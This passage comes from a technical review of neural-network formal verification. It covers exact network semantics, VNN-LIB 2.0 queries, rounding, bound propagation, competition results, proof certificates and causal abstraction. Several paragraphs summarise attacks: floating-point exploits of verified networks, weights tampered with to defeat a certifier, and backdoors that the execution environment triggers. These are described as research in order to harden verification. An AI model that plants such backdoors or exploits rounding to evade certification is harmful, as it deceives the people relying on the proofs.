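| 1 | The number format, including what happens on overflow | The order of additions, the method for computing exp or tanh |
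| 2 | Every single operation, in order | Whether the chip rounds between a multiplication and an addition |
| 3 | How the operations map onto the hardware | Nothing: the outputs match bit for bit |

They judge that ONNX more or less reaches level 0 but falls short of level 1. For example, it records that a number is an 8-bit integer, but not what 127 + 1 should give.

They tested the whole chain on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. No available code generator supported one of its operations, so they rebuilt the network by hand in another tool. They then calculated how much the deployed outputs could differ from the original ones without breaking any accuracy requirement. For example, the average error could be at most 0.07, and the trained network's was 0.053, which left 0.017 for deployment. The strictest of the eight requirements left 0.008. On 4,288 test inputs, the 32-bit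 program on the embedded chip differed from the original by at most 0.0000007. A simulated 16-bit version differed by 0.003, which is within the limit, but a version using BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, exceeded it with a difference of 0.02. The differences could be larger on inputs that were not tested.

A working group formed in 2024 is writing a safety-related version of ONNX with precise definitions, but it had announced no release date when *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reported on it. One early product is *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a collection of ONNX operators specified in the verification tool Why3. Each operator has a mathematical definition and a lower-level implementation, with a proof that the implementation refines the definition. Why3 then generates C code from the implementation. A network built entirely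 from these operators would come close to what Centaur had, a single source text for both the theorem and the product. So far the collection covers only some ONNX operators.

### Stating the query exactly

VNN-LIB 1.0, a language for stating properties, had no formal grammar, and verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of it. It also had no number types, so users couldn't specify whether a property concerned real numbers or 32-bit ones. Each query could cover only one network, so people who wanted to compare two networks merged them into one file, which meant the file they verified was not one they deployed.

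Roy and colleagues fixed these problems in version 2.0, published in May 2026. It has a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of what each query asks, all checked for consistency in the theorem prover Agda. Queries can mention several networks, and also values inside a network. Here is part of a query about Bollig's approximate maximum network:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
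  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 100.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 100.0)))
(assert (and (> Y[0] (+ X[0] 1.0)) (> Y[0] (+ X[1] 1.0))))
```

The query describes a violation, which is an output more than 1 above both inputs. If the verifier shows that no input satisfies all the assertions, the network's output never exceeds the larger input by more than 1. Here the verifier could instead return an input that causes a violation, such as (100, 0).

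A property written with the type `float32` is about the network as it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Most verifiers can't check such a property, so the language also has a type called `real`. A user who writes `real` explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may not hold for the program that runs.

The new standard still relies on ONNX to define the operators. Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of everything a network format has to supply, including the function that each network computes. Somebody has to fill in that list for each version of ONNX. Until then, a query places exact conditions on a function f that has no exact definition.

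### When rounding changes the answer

Training software mostly uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits. The next such number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, and adding 1 to the first gives 16,777,216 again. The order of a sum can therefore change its sign:

```
((16777216 + 1) − 16777216) − 0.5  =  −0.5
((16777216 − 16777216) + 1) − 0.5  =   0.5
```

The exact answer is 0.5. If the sum is a network's score for "dog" minus its score for "cat", one program answers "cat" and another answers "dog", with the same weights and picture.

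ONNX doesn't record the order of additions. Chips add many numbers in parallel. Cordeiro and colleagues also describe runtimes that choose between several convolution algorithms during execution or merge neighbouring layers to save time. An engineer may not know which order a program uses, but *TAO* (2025) mentions a tool, FPRev, that finds the order by measurement.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can make a proof untrue of the program that runs. They took pictures for which a verifier had proved that no small change could alter the label, and dimmed each one until the proof only just succeeded. Then they searched among the small changes covered by the proof for one that made the running program give a different label. They tried 32 pictures from each of two datasets on five implementations of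 convolution, and found such a change in 82 of the 320 cases. They found one in 32 of the 64 cases for a fast but less accurate algorithm on a graphics chip, and in 8 of the 64 for ordinary matrix multiplication on the same chip.

Those pictures were chosen to lie at the very edge of what the verifier could prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether ordinary pictures are at risk too, using a certifier that is itself formally verified and calculates without rounding. The certifier looks at the margin, the amount by which the winning score exceeds another score, and checks that

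margin > L · ε

where ε is the largest allowed change to the picture and L limits how fast the margin can change. L is usually an overestimate, which might have left enough room for rounding. For three normally trained networks it did in practice. Murray searched around the certified test pictures at the usual values of ε and found no contradiction. Contradictions did exist for specially constructed pictures, but only with ε at or below about 0.000002.

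Murray then tampered with the weights. Adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer, and subtracting its effect in the output layer, changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the small digits are lost when the large numbers are rounded, as in the sum above, and the rounding errors grow about a millionfold. The altered digit-recognition network still labelled 98.33% of test pictures correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 pictures, but for 24 of them Murray found a nearby picture that the network labelled differently. For similarly altered networks trained on clothing and on small colour photographs, the search found such counterexamples for 2.5% and 7.9% of the approved pictures. The true figures may be higher, since the search can miss cases.

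So rounding seems a minor risk for a network that its own developer trained in 32-bit arithmetic, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier. Murray also describes work by Szász and colleagues (2025), who planted backdoors that the execution environment triggers. Even on an ordinary input, the network can misbehave because the chip adds numbers in a certain order or uses a certain precision. A verifier that models only real-number arithmetic cannot represent that trigger.

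### Proofs that include the rounding

Murray's remedy is to add a term to the check:

margin > L · ε + D

D is an upper bound on how far rounding can move the margin for any picture within ε of the original. A larger L couldn't account for rounding, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had contradicted. It also kept at least 98.3% of the useful certificates on four of five image networks, and 76.6% on the fifth. But with 16-bit numbers, D becomes so large that no certificate passes the check, and many specialised chips use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

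Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier that ran these experiments is an unverified Python program. The theory also assumes standard rounding after every operation, so it doesn't yet cover the merged operations and special arithmetic that many accelerators use. Most leading verifiers ignore rounding both in the network and in their own calculations.

Another approach is to verify the program's own code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error this can catch. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of 15.0000029 gives 0.9374999, so a proof that relied on SoftSign being monotone would be wrong about the program.

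General software verifiers are still poor at checking the code that implements a neural network. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of such code in C, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and left the rest undecided. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

Developers can also avoid the problem by converting the network to integer arithmetic, usually 8-bit. Jia and Rinard suggested this in 2020. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, so the verifier and the chip can agree exactly. The conversion changes the network, so the developer has to verify the integer version. Mainstream solvers are built for real numbers, so this requires different ones.

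### From feet to input vectors

A property can also go wrong before any arithmetic starts. Engineers think in feet and degrees, but developers usually rescale a network's inputs to small numbers around zero. Suppose a collision-avoidance network expects

x = (distance in feet − 20,000) / 60,000

A property about distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet must then restrict x to between about −0.3083 and −0.3033. If the engineer forgets the conversion and writes 1,500 ≤ x ≤ 1,800, the query is about aircraft at least 90 million feet away. The verifier may well prove this property, and the result won't show that the proof is useless.

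Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Let e be the conversion from measurements to the input vector, and u the conversion from the network's output to an action. They divide the argument into three lemmas:

```
1. The network f has the vector-level property.
2. For every network g: if g has the vector-level property,
   then u(g(e(...))) has the property in real units.
3. For every function h: if h has the property in real units,
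   then the program that uses h is correct.
```

In the specification language Vehicle, the engineer states the property in feet and includes e and u in the specification. A compiler produces the vector-level query for the verifier, so nobody has to convert the numbers by hand. Vehicle can also pass the result to Agda, where an engineer can prove the third lemma. Cordeiro and colleagues knew of no other language that handled this gap.

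The conversions are also programs, and they can differ between training and deployment. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy between platforms for a complete image-recognition system, including camera noise and the software that prepares the pictures.

### After retraining

Lemmas 2 and 3 hold for every network, so they remain valid after retraining as long as the conversions stay the same, but Lemma 1 must be checked again. Centaur's proofs usually still worked without help after everyday design edits, whereas retraining can change every weight at once. The query is still valid, but the verifier's earlier calculation used the old weights. If the new check fails, the failure can't be traced to a particular edit. Even repeating the same training on another platform can produce a noticeably different network, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite a case in which the accuracy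 differed by 2.9%.

Some properties take little time to verify again from scratch. Murray's certifier needs 5.5 seconds of preparation for a new digit-recognition network and about 2 milliseconds per picture in its fastest mode, so a laptop can recheck all 10,000 test pictures in about 25 seconds. Reusing earlier work matters more for slow checks, such as the one that took Reluplex 50 hours.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can declare that one network is `isomorphic-to` another, meaning that they have the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues intend this for comparing a network with its retrained or compressed version. They expect verifiers to save a great deal of work by transferring ranges from one network to the other, but they don't report measurements.

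A comparison of this kind can extend an old proof to a retrained network. Suppose the old proof showed that the correct label's score leads by at least 0.5 throughout some region. If the verifier can show that retraining changed no score there by more than 0.2, the lead is still at least 0.1 and the property holds for the new network. Changes that small are plausible after a slight adjustment, but developers often retrain a network because they want different answers. If scores can change by 0.3, the lead could vanish, and the verifier has to examine the new network from the beginning.

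## Proving a network property automatically

Once an engineer has specified the network and the query, a verifier searches for an input that violates the property and computes limits on the network's possible outputs. If those limits rule out a violation, the property holds.

### A network with two ReLUs

The following network takes two inputs between 0 and 1:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
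y  = h1 + h2
```

For the inputs 0.9 and 0.2, h1 is 0.7, h2 is 0 and y is 0.7. The network computes the distance between its inputs, |x1 − x2|, which can't exceed 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y ≤ 1.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each value from the ranges of the values before it. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to settle whether y can exceed 1. The method keeps a separate range for each value, and these ranges don't record that h1 and h2 can't both be positive. GL's formulas for circuits do record such dependencies.

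The verifier can recover the lost fact by splitting the problem on the sign of x1 − x2:

| Case | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ x2 | x1 − x2 | 0 | x1 − x2 |
| x1 < x2 | 0 | x2 − x1 | x2 − x1 |

In each case, no ReLUs remain and y is the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1, so y ≤ 1. The table also proves the complete specification, y = |x1 − x2|, because its last column is the definition of the absolute value.

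A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting each input's range in half gives four boxes, and interval arithmetic proves y ≤ 1 in each. If both inputs are at most 0.5, for example, each difference is at most 0.5 and y is at most 1. But no finite number of boxes proves y = |x1 − x2|, because some boxes always straddle the line x1 = x2, and in those boxes the intervals for h1 and h2 both reach above zero. Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and splits on ReLUs in larger networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

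A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when some input violates it. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. Splitting into cases until every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive gives a complete method for ReLU networks, because the network is linear in each case. Some tools are not sound. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near those that produce the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it found stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

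### Exact encodings

An SMT solver can take the network and the violation together as one list of conditions:

```
0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,   0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1,   z = x1 − x2
h1 ≥ 0,  and if z ≥ 0 then h1 = z   else h1 ≤ 0
h2 ≥ 0,  and if z ≤ 0 then h2 = −z  else h2 ≤ 0
y = h1 + h2
y > 1
```

No numbers satisfy every line, so y ≤ 1 always holds. For the complete specification, the last line becomes "z ≥ 0 and y ≠ z, or z < 0 and y ≠ −z". Properties that relate an output to an input in this way used to be awkward to state for verifiers. The network in one competition benchmark needed extra connections that carried the inputs through to the output, because VNN-LIB 1.0 couldn't express the property otherwise.

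A mixed-integer solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For h = ReLU(z), with z known to lie between l and u, the encoding uses a variable a that is 1 if the ReLU passes z through and 0 if it outputs zero:

```
h ≥ 0,   h ≥ z,   h ≤ a·u,   h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
```

If a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force h to be 0. The encoding is exact, but with n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of values for the variables a. A network from the ACAS Xu benchmark has 300 ReLUs, so it could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

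### Linear relaxation and bound propagation

The problem becomes much easier if a may take any value between 0 and 1, because only linear inequalities remain. The two upper limits on h then allow the most when a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives

```
h ≥ 0,   h ≥ z,   h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)        for l < 0 < u
```

On a graph of h against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) uses the same relaxation. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs zero, so neither case needs a triangle.

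In the example, z lies between −1 and 1, so h1 ≤ (z + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding the two cancels z, much as the carry between the two halves of the 8-bit adder cancelled, and proves y ≤ 1 without any split. The relaxation is too loose to prove the complete specification. Its lower limits prove y ≥ |z|, but at z = 0 the triangles allow h1 and h2 each to be as large as 1/2, so y can be 1 where the real network gives 0.

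The error a triangle introduces depends on the range of z. At z = 0, it allows h to be too large by up to −ul/(u − l), which is 0.5 for the range −1 to 1 but only 0.09 for the range −0.1 to 1. A loose range in an early layer therefore makes the triangles in all later layers larger.

Solving a linear program for every neuron takes too long in a large network, so most tools use bound propagation. They replace each ReLU with one linear upper limit and one linear lower limit, then substitute backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. The lower limit h ≥ αz is valid for any α from 0 to 1, but the choice of α affects the final bound. With α = 1 for h1 and α = 0 for h2, the result is y ≥ z, while α = 0 for both gives only y ≥ 0. α-CROWN improves these slopes step by step, much as training improves weights. The calculation consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which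 graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

Qin and colleagues also relaxed the property itself. They trained a network to predict the motion of a damped pendulum and checked that the predicted energy never increases. Energy depends on the square of the speed, so neither the property nor its violation is linear.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines relaxation, which is fast but may be inconclusive, with splitting, which is conclusive but may take too long to be practical. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If they prove the property, it stops. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample, typically by moving an input in small steps in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If that fails, it picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into active and inactive cases, and repeats the procedure on each.

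*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) gives the example of a network with four ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which makes 16 combinations. The initial bounds are inconclusive, so the verifier splits on the fourth ReLU. When that ReLU is inactive, the bounds prove the property for all 8 combinations at once. Splitting the active case on the second ReLU settles 4 more, and splitting what remains on the first ReLU settles the last 4 in two pairs, so the proof needs four cases instead of 16.

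A split also improves the bounds on other neurons if the verifier uses the new condition. In the two-ReLU example, if x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then x2 − x1 ≤ 0, so one split decides both ReLUs. Plain interval arithmetic would not show this, because x1 and x2 can still each be anything from 0 to 1. β-CROWN, an extension of α-CROWN, includes the split conditions in bound propagation. The verifier that uses both, α,β-CROWN, won the competition in 2026.

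### Why circuits are easier

SAT solvers split cases too, and checking a ReLU network is at least as hard as SAT, because a network can compute a Boolean formula. If every input is 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is 1 when the bracket (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) is false and 0 when it is true. A network with one such ReLU per bracket can subtract them all from 1, so that its output is 1 exactly when every bracket is true. A second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs. For inputs from 0 to 1, this sum is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some inputs in that range make the first output 1 and the second 0.

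Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and a violating input can be checked quickly by running the network, so the problem is NP-complete, like SAT. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that if every true property had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which would settle a major open problem.

The worst cases are thus equally bad, and the difference in practice must come from the problems people actually pose. One proposed explanation is that people design circuits, whereas nobody designs a network's weights. Bollig's two small maximum networks offer a test. The second has opaque weights, but for inputs from 0 to 100 it consists of three linear pieces:

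| Region | Output |
|---|---|
| x1 < x2 | 0.07 − 0.0048·x1 + 0.9972·x2 |
| x1 ≥ x2 and 1.13·x2 ≥ 0.1·x1 | 0.07 + 0.9943·x1 − 0.0019·x2 |
| All other inputs | 0.07 + 1.0783·x1 − 0.9511·x2 |

A linear formula's error is largest at a corner of its region, so checking a few corners shows that the output is never more than 0.69 below the true maximum or 7.9 above it. This proof is no harder for a solver than proving the designed network correct. Weights that people can't interpret are not in themselves a problem for the solver.

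The way a network represents a function affects how hard the network is to verify. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. In 2026 the two leading verifiers still solved all 120 instances of the benchmark built with it, but a simple baseline that uses bound propagation without splitting solved only 43%.

A second explanation is regularity, which lets one lemma cover every stage of an adder. A network's layers also repeat one operation, multiplying and adding, but each neuron has different weights, so a lemma about one neuron does not help with the next. The competition includes unusually regular networks called two-level lattices. Several general-purpose tools solved all 32 instances, although the largest network has 67 million parameters (weights and other trained numbers). This fits the explanation, but the tools may also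 have succeeded because most of those weights are zero or because the networks have only two inputs.

The evidence is stronger for a third explanation, that a circuit and its specification often compute the same intermediate values. A solver can prove those values equal first, then use that to prove the outputs equal. For example, Swords's bit-counter proof became much faster once the specification added the bits in the same order as the circuit. A robustness property has no second calculation whose intermediate values could match the network's. Two versions of the same network have corresponding neurons, but after retraining their values are only similar, not equal, and small differences can grow from layer to layer.

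Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, by penalising loose bounds during training. For six image classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 robustness questions within 1,000 seconds each. However, the guarantees reduce accuracy. A network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 in each pixel's brightness labelled 84% of ordinary test pictures correctly, while one of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 labelled 57% correctly.

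### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Each year, VNN-COMP runs competing verifiers on a shared set of problems, using rented machines of equal cost. In 2025 it had 8 teams, 16 main benchmarks and 9 additional ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition compared 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks and 6 additional ones. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main instances (94%), meaning that it either proved the property or found a counterexample within the time limit.

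The table gives the best result on a selection of benchmarks. Where a benchmark's description doesn't state a single time limit, the figure is the average.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same label throughout a box | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings nearly satisfy grid constraints | 10 min | 68 of 69 |
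| Learned indexes and similar | 33,000 to 37 million | Bounded error, monotonicity | 111 s | 194 of 194 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Networks trained for verification | Not listed | Robustness | 6 min | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Robustness | 8 min | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16 picture classifier | 138 million | Robustness | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

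In 2019 Qin and colleagues wrote that nobody had scaled complete methods beyond networks with a few thousand parameters. Network size has since become a poor guide to difficulty. The winner had no trouble with the largest network in the table, partly because some of that network's properties allow only a single pixel to change. Difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs the bounds leave undecided, which in turn depends on the size of the region the property covers.

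The solved shares also depend on how people chose the instances. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed pictures that a basic method could verify. For the networks trained for verification, they deliberately included 18 instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. On the traffic signs, the tools solved 36 instances, all by finding counterexamples rather than proving the property. Those networks round their internal values to −1 or 1, so a tiny change can flip a value from one to the other. Counterexamples also settled all 50 instances of a new benchmark on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone.

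### Transformers

Splitting on ReLUs doesn't make all of a transformer's operations linear. Its attention layers multiply computed values by each other and apply softmax, which uses the exponential function to turn scores into proportions. A verifier can bound the exponential from above with a straight line joining the ends of its curve. For inputs from 0 to 1, that line is at most about 0.21 too high. Splitting the range in half reduces the error to less than 0.07. More splits reduce it further but never to zero, whereas a single split removes the error for a ReLU.

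The competition's main transformer benchmark uses two networks that classify small colour pictures. Their proposers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible. The networks have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they label only 60% and 62% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The property to prove is that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1/255 never changes the label. With a time limit of 100 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances.

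Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 and came first. This result is hard to trust because the proposers had removed the pictures for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 100%. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 answers may still be right, but the competition results cannot confirm it.

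Verifiers can handle larger transformers when the inputs are few. One benchmark combines a network that generates images of a car ahead with a network that estimates the car's distance. Some of these combinations contain transformers, and they have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs each. The best tools solved 20 of 21 instances.

None of the benchmarks requires a proof about a whole language model. The closest is the sentence classifier in the table, which recognises questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Each sentence is reworded in several ways, and the verifier checks that a small network correctly labels every point in the smallest box containing the resulting points. The proof doesn't cover the language model, or any rewording that lands outside the box. Even with these limits,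 662 of the 1,080 properties were false.

### Errors in verifiers

Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. In 2026 eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer on the main benchmarks that the organisers counted as incorrect:

| Tool | Answers counted as incorrect |
|---|---|
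| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These figures include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. A last-minute bug in Agate, for instance, corrupted the counterexamples it returned.

False proofs are the more dangerous kind of error and the harder to detect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks help expose false proofs. One consists of networks built from Boolean formulas whose answers are known in advance, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that the usual searches rarely find.

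Until 2026 the organisers also accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the limits in the query, to allow for rounding. Two contradictory answers could therefore both be correct, since a property might hold within the stated limits and fail just outside them. A counterexample's input must now meet the limits exactly. If its output misses the required value by less than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer doesn't count as evidence against a tool that reported a proof.

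AI has made such tools much easier to write. Two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck in two months, and it came second with 3,108 solved instances and no recorded errors. Reading all of that code to make sure it is sound would defeat much of the purpose of having AI write it, so a check that doesn't depend on the code is even more useful.

### Certificates

A verifier can supply evidence that a much simpler program checks. For a false property, the counterexample is enough. For a true one, the certificate records the case splits and, for each case, a list of multipliers that turn the conditions into the desired bound. In the case x1 ≥ x2 of the two-ReLU example, every multiplier is 1:

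```
y − h1 − h2    =  0      × 1
h1 − x1 + x2   =  0      × 1
h2             =  0      × 1
x1             ≤  1      × 1
−x2            ≤  0      × 1
----------------------------
y              ≤  1
```

The sum contradicts the assumed violation, y > 1. The other case is the same with x1 and x2 exchanged, and the two cases cover every input. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. A solver is needed to find the multipliers, which can then be checked using only multiplication and addition. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time grows in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the conditions.

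In 2022, a version of Marabou became the first verifier to produce such certificates. Its checker was part of the same C++ program and used floating-point arithmetic, so the checker's rounding errors were a concern. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rewrote the checker in the theorem prover Imandra and proved it sound. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, point out that the Imandra checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers rely on, which limits it to small networks.

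PICID, their own verifier, is closer in design to the tools used for hardware. A SAT solver chooses the splits, while Marabou handles the arithmetic. When a case is impossible, PICID uses the certificate to find which splits the contradiction depended on, and the SAT solver then avoids every other case that contains the same combination. PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and an independent program checks them with exact arithmetic. More than 99% passed. PICID gave one wrong answer, and the proof for that query indicated which steps might have caused it.

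The certificates still have gaps. If rounding makes a list of multipliers invalid, PICID marks the step as unproven and leaves it to another solver. Its proofs also don't cover the preprocessing that simplifies the network before the search begins. Nobody has formally verified the independent checker, though it is smaller than the verifier.

Certificates can be enormous because their size grows with the number of splits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing unused steps, which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. Duong and colleagues instead store only the tree of splits, which keeps certificates short but means their checker has to solve every final case again. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with around 20,000 for a leading verifier, but it relies on Gurobi, a large commercial solver, and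 a bug in Gurobi could let a false proof through.

A theorem prover could also verify the bound calculations directly. *TorchLean* (2026) defines networks and basic bound propagation in Lean, but its version of the full α,β-CROWN method, with optimised slopes and splitting, was unfinished in February 2026.

Independent checking is well established for SAT, as in Centaur's proofs, but even a verified checker can have a bug that its theorem doesn't cover. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built a checker for SAT proofs, with a theorem that it accepts a proof only if the formula has no solution. One deliberately introduced bug, which swapped two exit commands, passed verification even though it made the checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The theorem originally covered only the checker's decision, and it now also covers the printed message.

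VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal, and Isac and colleagues know of only a handful of network verifiers that can produce them.

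## Dividing a network at its internal representations

Centaur's engineers divided their proof at the uops. To do the same for a network, an engineer needs a dividing point inside it and an exact description of what passes through that point.

The boundaries between layers are exact dividing points. If f₁ stands for the first few layers and f₂ for the rest, then f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)) without any error. Two lemmas then prove that every input satisfying P gives an output satisfying Q:

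```
Lemma 1:  for all x with P(x):  f₁(x) lies in S
Lemma 2:  for all h in S:       Q(f₂(h)) holds
```

S, a set of possible values at the boundary, takes the place of an intermediate specification. Bound propagation already produces sets of this kind, usually a range for each neuron, but they can be too loose. For the network that computes |x1 − x2|, ranges alone could not rule out an output of 2. If S also requires h1 or h2 to be 0, the output is the larger of the two, so it can't exceed 1. Someone has to understand the roles of h1 and h2 to think of that condition.

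Unlike a uop's definition, a range calculated from a network's weights has no independent meaning, and after retraining it may no longer hold.

Some mechanistic interpretability researchers look inside trained networks for features, which are patterns in a layer's values that correspond to something recognisable, such as a biological topic. Others try to recover the algorithm a network carries out. Unlike layer boundaries, features and algorithms have meaning, but trained networks usually match them only approximately.

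### Causal abstraction

To say precisely when a network carries out an algorithm, researchers use causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from psychology. Given two pairs of objects, one has to decide whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both match or both differ. An obvious algorithm is

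```
B1 = (x1 equals x2)
B2 = (x3 equals x4)
C  = (B1 equals B2)
```

They also give a small network that does this for inputs of 0 and 1. Its first layer contains two copies of the pair of ReLUs that computed |x1 − x2|:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)        h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)        h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

a = h1 + h2               b = h3 + h4
y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99·(a + b))
```

To read the network in the algorithm's terms, let B1 be true when h1 equals h2, B2 true when h3 equals h4, and C true when y is 0.

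For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so C should be false. The network gives a = 0, b = 1 and y = 0.01, which is correct. An interchange intervention copies internal values from one run into another. If we also run the network on (1, 0, 0, 0) and copy the values of h1 and h2 from that run into the first, a and b are then both 1, y is 0, and the network's answer changes to true. The algorithm's answer changes in the same way if we overwrite B1 with "false", because B2 is false too.

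The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree after every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm. As an equation, this is

τ(run(network, i)) = run(algorithm, ω(i))

where τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's and ω translates the intervention. The equation has the same shape as Burch and Dill's correctness condition:

```
network's values    ---- run the rest ---->  network's output
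       |                                            |
   translate                                    translate
       v                                            v
algorithm's values  ---- run the rest ---->  algorithm's output
```

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formalizes the connection by showing that many definitions of causal abstraction are special cases of a natural transformation, which in category theory is a family of commuting diagrams.

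A network needs a separate diagram for each layer, whereas one diagram is enough for a processor. Flushing the pipeline completely determines Burch and Dill's abstraction function, but nobody knows in advance how a trained network stores B1, so the network's abstraction function has to be found another way.

In the small network, h1 and h2 belong to B1 alone. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the equation alone doesn't specify where a network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns every variable its own group of neurons. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers who trained a network on this task couldn't find such groups, but they did find the algorithm after rotating a layer's values so that each new coordinate mixed several neurons.

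They found the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search, which repeatedly swaps part of the rotated values between two inputs and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts. It is measured on a sample of swaps, so even a score of 100% doesn't prove that the equation always holds.

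### Maps that fit any algorithm

A rotation is a simple map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof relies on some mild assumptions, such as that each layer retains enough information to identify the input and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm's answer itself, then set internal values that make the later layers produce it.

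The effect also appears in practice. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to models whose weights were still random. They also matched it to small trained models that had never learned the task.

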